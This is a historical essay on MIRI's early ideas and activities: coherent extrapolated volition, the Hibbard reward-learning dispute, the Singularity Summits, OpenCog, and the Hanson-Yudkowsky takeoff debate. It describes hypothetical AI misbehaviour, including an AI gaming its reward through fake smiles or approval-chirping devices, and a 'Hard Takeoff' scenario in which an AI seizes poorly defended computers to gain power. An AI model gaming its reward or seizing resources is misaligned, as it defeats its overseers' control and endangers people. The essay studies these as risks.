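Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, about six billion people at the time. He defended this choice with an odd but good thought experiment about how to advise al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and honestly fear getting it wrong. They would refuse to adopt an outsider's values, but an outsider could advise them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world. They would want the outsider to follow the same advice, so Yudkowsky followed it.

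Yudkowsky did not expect people to agree on everything. The AI would act only where their volitions cohered, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there was an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. The AI should not make people eat more cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's wishes diverged, it would leave the choice open. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the project should fail "visibly and safely".

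This was meant only as a starting point, or "initial dynamic". The AI would use it to work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing. In *Collective Volition*, a message he sent to the SL4 mailing list that June, Yudkowsky (2004) described the AI as a process "that defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". The same idea of an approximation had run through *Creating Friendly AI*.

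The most serious objection Yudkowsky acknowledged was that most people might not be nice even after extrapolation. If 80% of humanity were selfish at heart, their volitions might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or the majority might vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to forbid it in advance, because a programmer who did so would be imposing personal values on everyone. Christian Rovner, the Institute's volunteer coordinator, said that this made him uncomfortable and that he cared about rights that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten of them he would get at least three wrong.

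Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that someone from 1800 shown the year 2000 might well have said no, and he thought any good future was bound to contain something that would horrify us. If the judge said no, the programmers could try a different starting point, but he allowed them about three attempts, because with more they would in effect be picking the future they liked.

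Giving each person a separate wish would avoid the tyranny of the majority, but he rejected this as a starting point because it could not be undone. A collective process could decide to become an individual one, but separate wishes could never rewrite the rules that joined them. He had no good answer to the worry that a sufficiently detailed prediction of a person might itself be a conscious person, and he asked the questioner to ask again in a year.

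Yudkowsky did not fully deal with the problem that the programmers must define "knew more" and "thought faster" before the process can ask anyone anything. He acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different answers, and decided that this was acceptable as long as the results were good. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later critique, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract puzzle. A hunter-gatherer who learned enough might well come to care about the puzzle, and it would then be unclear whether the AI had discovered what he wanted all along or replaced it.

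Yudkowsky had limited confidence in the text. He added a note that it had gone out of date in two days and that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He was also so afraid of people enjoying speculation about what humanity's volition would contain that he made them pay the Institute to argue about it on SL4, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass valid until the Singularity.

### The chapter on global risk

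His next major text, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", was for readers who had never heard of the Institute. He began it in 2005 as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. In the draft of August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

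Much of the chapter concerns people's habit of imagining other minds as human. Yudkowsky argued that evolution makes people alike in their complex traits. If a trait needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so complex traits survive only when nearly everyone carries their parts. People can therefore predict one another quite well by imagining themselves in the other's place, but no such process makes an AI resemble its builders or other AIs. He also described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. When people retold the stories, they tended to treat the computer as being in one place and doing one thing at a time.

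Yudkowsky drew two practical conclusions. The first is that claims about what AIs will do usually leave out motive. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* reproduces his example of someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, without explaining why a superintelligence would want to bake them. The second is that engineers can make reliable predictions about a machine only if they chose a design they understand. Civil engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry thirty tons, but they can build a bridge that will. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would combine working algorithms without knowing why the whole worked, and would then believe that it was friendly.

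The argument about alien minds is weaker than it looks, because the range of possible minds may be enormous without the ones people build being alien, and today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky's worry that people would build AI without understanding it has held up better. He compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and was wrong to doubt that training them could produce intelligence. But the people who now train them do not know in any detail how they work, as he had warned.

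In the chapter, Yudkowsky also asked readers to stop picturing intelligence as the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, which is tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a human. Humans had no claws or armour, but their intelligence eventually let them build tanks. This helps explain why he thought a superintelligence could win a conflict it began with no weapons, although it does not show how quickly such a system could appear.

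### The argument with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky used a published proposal by Hibbard as an example of a design that would go wrong. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had rejected Asimov-style laws too and suggested giving machines the emotion of love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy and punishing them when people were unhappy.

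The dispute began on SL4 in May 2003. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI could satisfy this goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. He gave the example of a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and then comes to understand her better. He also said that he valued the happy sound of his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

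Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter. His example now had the galaxy covered in "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" instead of mannequins. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* that a superintelligence could certainly tell such a picture from a human being. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognize a face.

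Yudkowsky's reply is the most important thing in the exchange. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that nobody hands the AI its code and asks whether it does what the programmers intended: "The AI *is* the code." He agreed that even a simple program can tell a smiley face from a smile, since the two images differ. What matters is which of them it counts as good. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked good, and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked bad. Two rules fit these examples equally well:

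- Good things are smiling humans.
- Good things are smile-shaped patterns.

The rules that fit the examples differ only over cases the AI has not encountered, such as a molecular smiley face. By the time it can make one, it may be too powerful for anyone to correct. More intelligence does not help, because the examples do not contain the information needed to choose between the rules. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an old story about a military program that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The argument does not depend on the story, which may be a legend.

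Hibbard made some good points in return. In 2004 he had already replaced fixed recognition with a scheme in which the machine kept learning what human happiness was, with people's agreement as its reward. He argued that humans classify things in much the same way, so a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a weak version of the proposal, and he listed six conditions for a fair test. One was that the AI should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people.

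Present-day language models support Hibbard on classification, since they learned from human examples what people mean by "human" and "happy". But Yudkowsky had foreseen the problem with the newer scheme, in which agreement is the reward. The AI may prefer tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" It can know that its programmers would not count this as agreement and still pursue it, because knowing what people meant is different from wanting it. Yudkowsky had called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal" in 2003, but he had shown only that training leaves room for a disastrous rule, not how likely an AI is to learn it.

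Yudkowsky retold the dispute as a warning in a later blog post, *Magical Categories*. Hibbard's relations with the Institute nevertheless improved. He and Muehlhauser held a friendly public discussion, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), and the Institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety the same year.

### Dating the turn

MIRI states on its website that the founders set up the Institute "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It dates to 2000–2003 both Yudkowsky's realization that there would be a problem and the decision to "focus most research efforts on ASI alignment", which means making a superintelligence's goals agree with human values. (The word "alignment" came into use much later.) These texts support the date for Yudkowsky's realization, but the date for the change in research is a little early. The Institute was starting Flare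 in 2001, and Yudkowsky was finishing a general theory of intelligence in 2002. Friendly AI can hardly have taken most of the research effort before about 2003, when the Institute cancelled Flare.

The turn began before the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, since Yudkowsky had published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* nine months earlier. Another common account dates the turn to the move, when the Institute supposedly took up the management of AI risk. That date fits only if "turn" means that the Institute began to address a wider public, since Yudkowsky started the chapter on global risk that year and the first Singularity Summit followed in 2006.

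The tax filings move more slowly. Timelines reproduces the purpose that the Institute declared in each period.

| Filing years | Key words | What the Institute meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Build the AI |
| 2007–2009 | "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Build it, and foster a community of researchers |
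| 2010–2012 | "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Work out how to build it safely |
| 2013 on | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Do research and give advice, and build an AI "as necessary" |

The 2007 wording may partly reflect the influence of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who became director of research that year and led OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI. In 2010 the Institute changed its declared aim from construction to theory and added the phrase "humanity surviving future technological advances" to the statement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's overview of its work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and the summary does not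 mention building anything.

The best single date for the change in belief is 2003, with *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the halfway point. Until about 2001 Yudkowsky expected to write the AI and make it friendly along the way, and afterwards he thought the theory had to come first. The Institute did not give up on building an AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky still hoped to raise the money, solve the problems and "set a superintelligence in motion" before anyone less careful could, and the 2013 statement still included building one as a last resort.

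### What became of the texts

Yudkowsky turned against *Creating Friendly AI* fairly quickly. When he circulated the draft chapter in June 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to the subject and asked people to link to it instead of the older book. Two days later he told Hibbard that the book was "a legitimate example of what not to do". He could not think of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory he had rederived. He stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

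MIRI now says on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved the alignment problem. It says its leaders had become pessimistic about their research by 2020. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. That September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former executive director of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

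In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* rated both regulation and giving up the technology as negative, and Yudkowsky predicted in it that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In May 2003 Hibbard called the neglect of politics a fundamental error, and argued that without a broad political movement for safe AI, unsafe AI was "a sure thing".

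## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

Under Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, the Institute started a yearly conference on the Singularity to reach a much larger public than the readers of the few mailing lists where Yudkowsky was explaining Friendly AI. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on May 13, 2006. Six more followed in San Francisco, San Jose and New York, the last in October 2012. That December the Institute sold the event to Singularity University.

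MIRI's web page *Singularity Summit* lists the event's founders as the Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had joined the Institute's Board of Advisors in February 2006.

| Year | Place | Attendance | Ticket | Some of the speakers | Recordings on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
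| 2006 | Stanford University | 1,300 | Free | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter | 1 of 15 |
| 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | About 1,000 | $50 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro | 2 of 25 |
| 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 500 | Paid | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner, Esther Dyson | 0 of 15 |
| 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | Over 800 | $498 | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Marcus Hutter | 2 of 31 |
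| 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | – | Paid | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Terry Sejnowski | 1 of 21 |
| 2011 | New York | – | Paid | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, David Ferrucci | 1 of 24 |
| 2012 | San Francisco | – | Paid | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Melanie Mitchell | 1 of 17 |

Some of the attendance figures are much more reliable than others. The weakest is the 1,300 for 2006, which comes from *Singularity Institute*, the copied encyclopedia article. The 2007 figure is an estimate from ticket sales of about $50,000 at $50 each. The 2008 figure is reliable because Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, announced a limit of 500, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that the event sold out. Forbes (2009) gave both the attendance and the price for 2009. For 2010 to 2012, the best guide is MIRI's statement that the Summit regularly drew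 over 800 people.

### What the Summit was for

The Institute wanted a mainstream audience. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that it had kept the price at $50 to attract many people and raise awareness, when such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. The 2009 Summit cost hundreds of dollars. In its description of the 2007 event, which the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha copied onto his blog, the Institute promised a debate about "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence" (Modha (2007), *The Singularity Summit 2007*).

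The Institute also wanted speakers whose reputations would make the subject respectable, and some of them were doubters. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, gave a talk in 2007 called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and in 2008 Kurzweil debated John Horgan, the journalist who later interviewed Yudkowsky. Including critics probably helped the Institute's standing, since a conference of believers alone would have been easier to dismiss.

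A LessWrong reader with no ties to the Institute explained the theory behind the summits in *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of its tax returns. Yudkowsky had written that people react with fright to ideas far more futuristic than the ones they know. If a respectable conference made those ideas familiar, experts interested in AI risk but afraid of looking foolish might start to work on it. This is plausible, but it would work much better if the speakers talked about AI risk.

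According to the same analysis, the Summit would attract donors. It may have, but it did not bring in Thiel, who had already matched $100,000 of other people's gifts the winter before the first one. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who became another of the Institute's largest donors, was matching donations by December 2010, ten months before he first spoke at a Summit, though he may have attended an earlier one.

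### How little of it was about AI risk

MIRI's page lists 148 recordings of talks, panels and introductions from the seven Summits. Judging by their titles, eight are plainly about the danger of AI or how to make it safe:

- In 2006, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks.
- In 2007, J. Storrs Hall proposed a revision of Asimov's laws, and Yudkowsky gave "The Challenge of Friendly AI".
- In 2009, Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive biases and giant risks", and Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Institute, on "Shaping the intelligence explosion".
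- In 2010, the robot maker David Hanson argued that characters are the key to Friendly AI.
- In 2011, Yudkowsky presented open problems in Friendly AI.
- In 2012, Muehlhauser gave "The Singularity, Promise and Peril".

Titles don't always show what a talk covered. "Cognitive biases and giant risks" doesn't mention AI, but a review by David Orban, reprinted in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), confirms that the talk dealt with the dangers of mishandling artificial general intelligence. A generous count would add about ten more talks, such as Max More's on whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom" and Omohundro's on self-improving AI, but the total would still be only about one recording in eight.

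The 2008 Summit had the subtitle "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", but none of its fifteen titles is about AI risk, though one is about robots putting people out of work. The 2010 program had more on repairing bodies than on making AI safe. Three of the Institute's leaders spoke that year. Yudkowsky's talk was "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", and that of Michael Vassar, its president, was "The Darwinian method". Ben Goertzel, who stepped down as research director that year, spoke on using AI against aging. Other speakers discussed a mouse that regenerates tissue, and the boundary between life and death.

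The press used the meaning of "Singularity" that fitted such a program. Forbes explained it in 2009 as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence, and The Daily Grail as the point when people will transcend their biological limits. Both definitions are close to Kurzweil's optimistic usage, and neither conveys the organizers' view that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The Summit did publicize the Institute's favourite word, and MIRI mentions a front-page article in TIME magazine, but much of what the public learned did not reflect the Institute's own ideas.

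### What it cost and what it earned

The first Summit cost $110,000, according to a comment on *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a blog post announcing the third Summit. Admission was free, so the Institute and its sponsors paid the full cost, which was slightly more than Thiel's matching gift of the previous winter.

*SIAI* gives the cost of the 2007 Summit as $101,577, based on the Institute's Form 990. Ticket sales of about $50,000 covered half of it. The tax return is a better source than the commenter, who had assumed that the second Summit "undoubtedly cost more" than the first. However, the return spreads the costs over several headings, which leaves room for error. *SIAI* also states that the Summit was free until 2008, but Emerson's invitation shows that only the first one was.

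In 2008 donors including Thiel promised two dollars for every dollar of registration fees, so a ticket brought the Institute three times its price. By 2010, *SIAI* reports, the Summit was producing a surplus. Its author did not yet have the 2010 tax return and was relying partly on conversations with the Institute's staff, so the surplus is likely but its size is unknown. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of the returns, gives the Institute's income from its programs:

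| Year | Program income | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | 17.4% |
| 2011 | $282,134 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | $295,086 | 18.1% |
| 2013 | $1,203 | 0.1% |

These sums are income before costs, not profit. Nearly all of the 2010 figure probably came from the Summit, the only source of program income in the earlier returns. The 2011 and 2012 figures may also include fees for the rationality training that the Institute began to offer. The sharp fall in 2013 is consistent with income from both sources, because by then the Institute no longer ran the Summit or the training.

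The 2010 figure also suggests that many people paid far less than $498. If more than 800 came, they paid under $200 each on average. The Lifeboat Foundation's online invitation to that Summit mentioned discounts and called the ticket a tax-deductible donation, "almost all" of which would support the Institute's research and academic work. That could be true of one extra ticket, since another guest adds little cost once the hall is booked, but it could be true of the tickets as a whole only if sponsors had paid nearly all the other costs.

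### Hassabis, Legg and Thiel

The Summit's best-documented effect on the wider world was helping to start the AI company DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded it with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit that August. Hassabis presented a route to AGI that combined neuroscience with machine learning. Legg spoke on how to measure intelligence and joined a panel with Yudkowsky.

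Hassabis told The New York Times, according to Business Insider, that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and had chosen chess as his "unique hook" because he knew Thiel loved the game. He pointed out to Thiel that the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths, and that the best players understand this. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

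The evidence for how Hassabis was introduced to Thiel is less direct. The main source is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography written with unusual access to Hassabis. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. The database LittleSis records more briefly that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. The accounts agree, but much of the agreement may come from Hassabis's own memory.

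Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and might well have found another way to do so without the Summit. But probably very few other investors would have funded an AGI company in 2010. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese writer's notes on the biography and a documentary, likens the investment to buying a lottery ticket and puts Thiel's share at nearly half the company. That implies a value of about $5 million for all of DeepMind, which Google later bought for $650 million.

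Thiel seems to have invested in DeepMind for reasons other than belief in the Institute's ideas. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, explains that he was comfortable with the company in 2010 partly because few others were. By late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream, and declined to invest more. He had meanwhile introduced Hassabis to Elon Musk, who according to Huxiu invested $5 million and cared mainly about AI safety.

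Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, but his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. People sometimes describe him and Thiel as its joint founding investors, a claim Tallinn called "moderately misleading" in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The people who ran the Summits thought nobody knew how to make AGI safe, but the conference helped one of the first companies that set out to build it get funding. The Institute could reasonably answer that somebody would have funded such a company sooner or later, and that it was better for the founders to have met Yudkowsky, though both claims are hard to test.

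### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

The case is much weaker for a link with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of its founders, spoke at the 2011 Summit in New York on "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". Tallinn spoke at the same event, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him as another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

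Two of the organization's founders spoke at the same Summit about three years before it was founded. The program and the title of Tegmark's talk do not show that the two men first met there, or that either of them got the idea there. If anything, the title suggests that Tegmark arrived with the theme already in mind. The Summit may well have helped lead to the organization, but this is an inference, whereas the influence of the meeting with Thiel was recalled by a participant.

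The same caution applies to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Peter Norvig, who wrote it with Stuart Russell, spoke at the 2007 Summit, and the December 2009 edition was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. The timing is consistent with the Summit having influenced the book, but Norvig and Russell could easily have come across the Institute's writings in some other way.

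The Summit could evidently attract a serious outsider without persuading him to support its organizers. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that he would attend that year's event and encouraged others to do the same. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

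### Was it off the Institute's topic?

When the Institute sold the Summit, Joshua Fox praised the decision and wrote that the event "was always off-topic for SI: more SU-like than SI-like" (quoted in Timelines). SI was the Institute, and SU was Singularity University, whose name suggests a much broader interest in new technology. The list of recordings supports his view that the Summit was off-topic for the Institute.

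*SIAI* makes the best case for the other side, which is that if the Summit pays for itself, any publicity is free and even one listener who takes up the problem is a gain. This argument leaves out the time the Summits took from a very small staff. Amy Willey Labenz, the Institute's chief operating officer from April 2010, was also executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012. The Institute was short of people, yet one of its senior managers was organizing talks on longevity and personal genomics.

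Fox's criticism is stronger for the later years than for the first. In 2006 the Institute was almost unknown and had good reason to associate itself with famous names. By 2011 it had LessWrong, which reached people who cared about its subject, and the Summit had not moved closer to that subject. Singularity University did not continue the conference in its old form. According to Timelines, some of the Summit's character survives in EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Labenz also organized EA Global in some years.

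## OpenCog and the arguments with Hanson and Goertzel, 2007 to 2010

Like the Summits, the Institute's support for OpenCog fitted badly with its fears about AI. In 2008, when Yudkowsky was warning that people might build an AI without understanding it, the Institute helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI.

### OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AI company called Novamente, became the Institute's director of research in 2007, the year the Institute added building AGI to its statement of purpose. Timelines reports that OpenCog started in 2008 with a grant from the Institute, and that Novamente donated a large body of code and designs dating from 2001 to 2007. That summer, Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, funded 11 interns to work on OpenCog.

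Goertzel hoped to reach general intelligence by combining several methods. The program would keep its knowledge in one shared network, where one part would reason with probabilities, another would evolve small programs, and each would help when the other got stuck. This was close to the plan that Yudkowsky had published in January 2000, before the Institute existed, in which volunteers and businesses would improve an open AI core. But the Institute had given up open development that September. In a chapter on global risk published the year OpenCog was founded, Yudkowsky warned against combining working algorithms without knowing why the whole worked, which is how a sceptic could have described OpenCog.

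Yudkowsky thought open code added to the danger. Anyone could take a promising version and run it with more computing power and less care, and nobody could withdraw it. If the first self-improving AI decides the future, a free design also helps people who have never heard of Friendly AI build such an AI sooner. But outsiders can find faults in open code, and Goertzel thought people would learn to make AGI safe by working openly and experimenting. In 2008 the danger was only theoretical, because OpenCog was nowhere near general intelligence.

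Goertzel described his time at the Institute in an October 2010 essay about its "Scary Idea", which is on the website of IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. He had never directed any of the Institute's research apart from OpenCog. He and the Institute occasionally discussed working more closely together, but never did. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader in 2009. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and in 2010 Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser.

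Goertzel said that by 2010 the Institute's researchers were avoiding practical work on AGI because of what they believed about the risk. He did not say that the Institute dropped OpenCog because it thought the project dangerous, and a new president with other priorities would explain the decision equally well.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the essay after commenters swamped one of his blog posts to tell him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One of them, probably with no direct link to the Institute, compared going ahead with an AGI that might be unsafe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel wanted to answer the belief behind these comments, which was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this,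 so he assembled one himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The AGI improves itself again and again, becomes enormously more intelligent, and people have little hope of stopping it.
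4. Unless the AGI started with a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

**Conclusion:** whoever builds an advanced AGI without such a design will probably cause the end of humanity.

Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. The claim he doubted most was that human values are fragile. He considered them robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. He had no strong opinion on how a hard takeoff would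 end.

His argument about values is weak. Human values have changed a great deal, but always in the same kind of brain, so history does not show what would happen to an approximate copy of those values in a machine that rewrites itself. His doubt about the takeoff is more serious, because gradual progress would give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine has to assume some laws of physics, and physicists revise those. It also needs an exact definition of "safe", but people mostly know their values through experience and could not write them down. He suspected that any AGI efficient enough to run on real computers would be partly unpredictable. He thought GOLEM, one of his own designs, might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical.

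Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch for dangerous technology. He was much more worried about malicious people using early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He also thought people would die because of delay, since an advanced AGI could help cure diseases.

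Defenders of the Institute replied that Goertzel had conceded a great deal by accepting that AGI could wipe out humanity. They argued that unless its makers understand an AI's goals precisely, the goals will be slightly wrong, and that slightly wrong goals are disastrous in a powerful enough AI. Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard suggests a better reply. An artificial toddler may behave well because it has learned the right rule, or because it has learned a wrong rule that produces the same behavior in a nursery. Goertzel's experiments could fail to show which rule the AGI had learned until it was powerful enough for the difference to be dangerous.

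That is a reason not to rely on experiments alone, but it does not make them useless. The Institute's theory had not produced a safe design either. Safety researchers now do much of their work by testing existing models, roughly as Goertzel recommended.

Goertzel named Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom as people who knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom turned out to be a poor example, since Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, reported that Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a few government-approved researchers.

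The disagreement stayed friendly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with a list of points on which the two agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course in any case.

How dangerous OpenCog was depended mostly on whether there would be a hard takeoff. If AIs improve slowly, or if many projects improve together, one careless project does limited harm. Yudkowsky had argued with Robin Hanson about this two years before Goertzel's essay.

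### Hanson's case against a lone project

The debate took place in November and December 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both men wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with some earlier ones and the transcript of a live debate in June 2011. Yudkowsky used "foom", an imitation of the sound of an explosion, for a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected such an AI to quickly invent things that would take people decades.

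Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on this plan, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without coming close to dominating anything. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as crucial ideas, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea.

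Hanson found that being first had mattered less with each of the three great accelerations of the past: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. The region around Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early, but it did not take over the world. Hanson attributed the change to useful information leaking more easily than it used to.

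The weakness of this evidence is that in all these cases human brains did the inventing. Yudkowsky built his answer on that point.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky argued that processes that improve other things had hardly ever improved themselves. Natural selection, for example, produces better animals without becoming much better at selecting. He expected a seed AI to be the first real exception.

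*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares Engelbart to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it yields each year. The man's income rises once and then stays flat. He would have to keep reinvesting to get compound growth. Engelbart's tools made his team a little more productive, but not enough to produce the next round of improvements.

Yudkowsky made the same point about computer chips. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. But if the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in his 1996 essay. He now offered this only as an illustration and said it was "not the tiniest bit realistic".

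Hanson replied that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also questioned the theory behind it, arguing that if changes to the improver itself matter most, history's biggest accelerations should have followed such changes, but farming seemed to have led to writing and not the reverse. Yudkowsky said he was interested in how fast useful information accumulates and had not meant to predict economic growth. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such changes to cause the next acceleration if they had not caused past ones. Yudkowsky's only answer was to insist that a fully self-improving AI would be unlike anything before it.

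He did have other grounds for expecting a jump. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, and each improvement then brings further ones sooner. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction starts.

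In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Hanson agreed that someone should work on the possibility and thought Yudkowsky was a good candidate, but he considered the scenario unlikely.

### What each side needs to be true

A simple growth rule makes the disagreement clearer:

dI/dt = c × I^a

Here I is how capable an AI project is, dI/dt is how fast it is improving, c sets the overall speed, and a measures how much greater capability helps further improvement. If a is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If a is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If a is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, so in reality something must stop it first.

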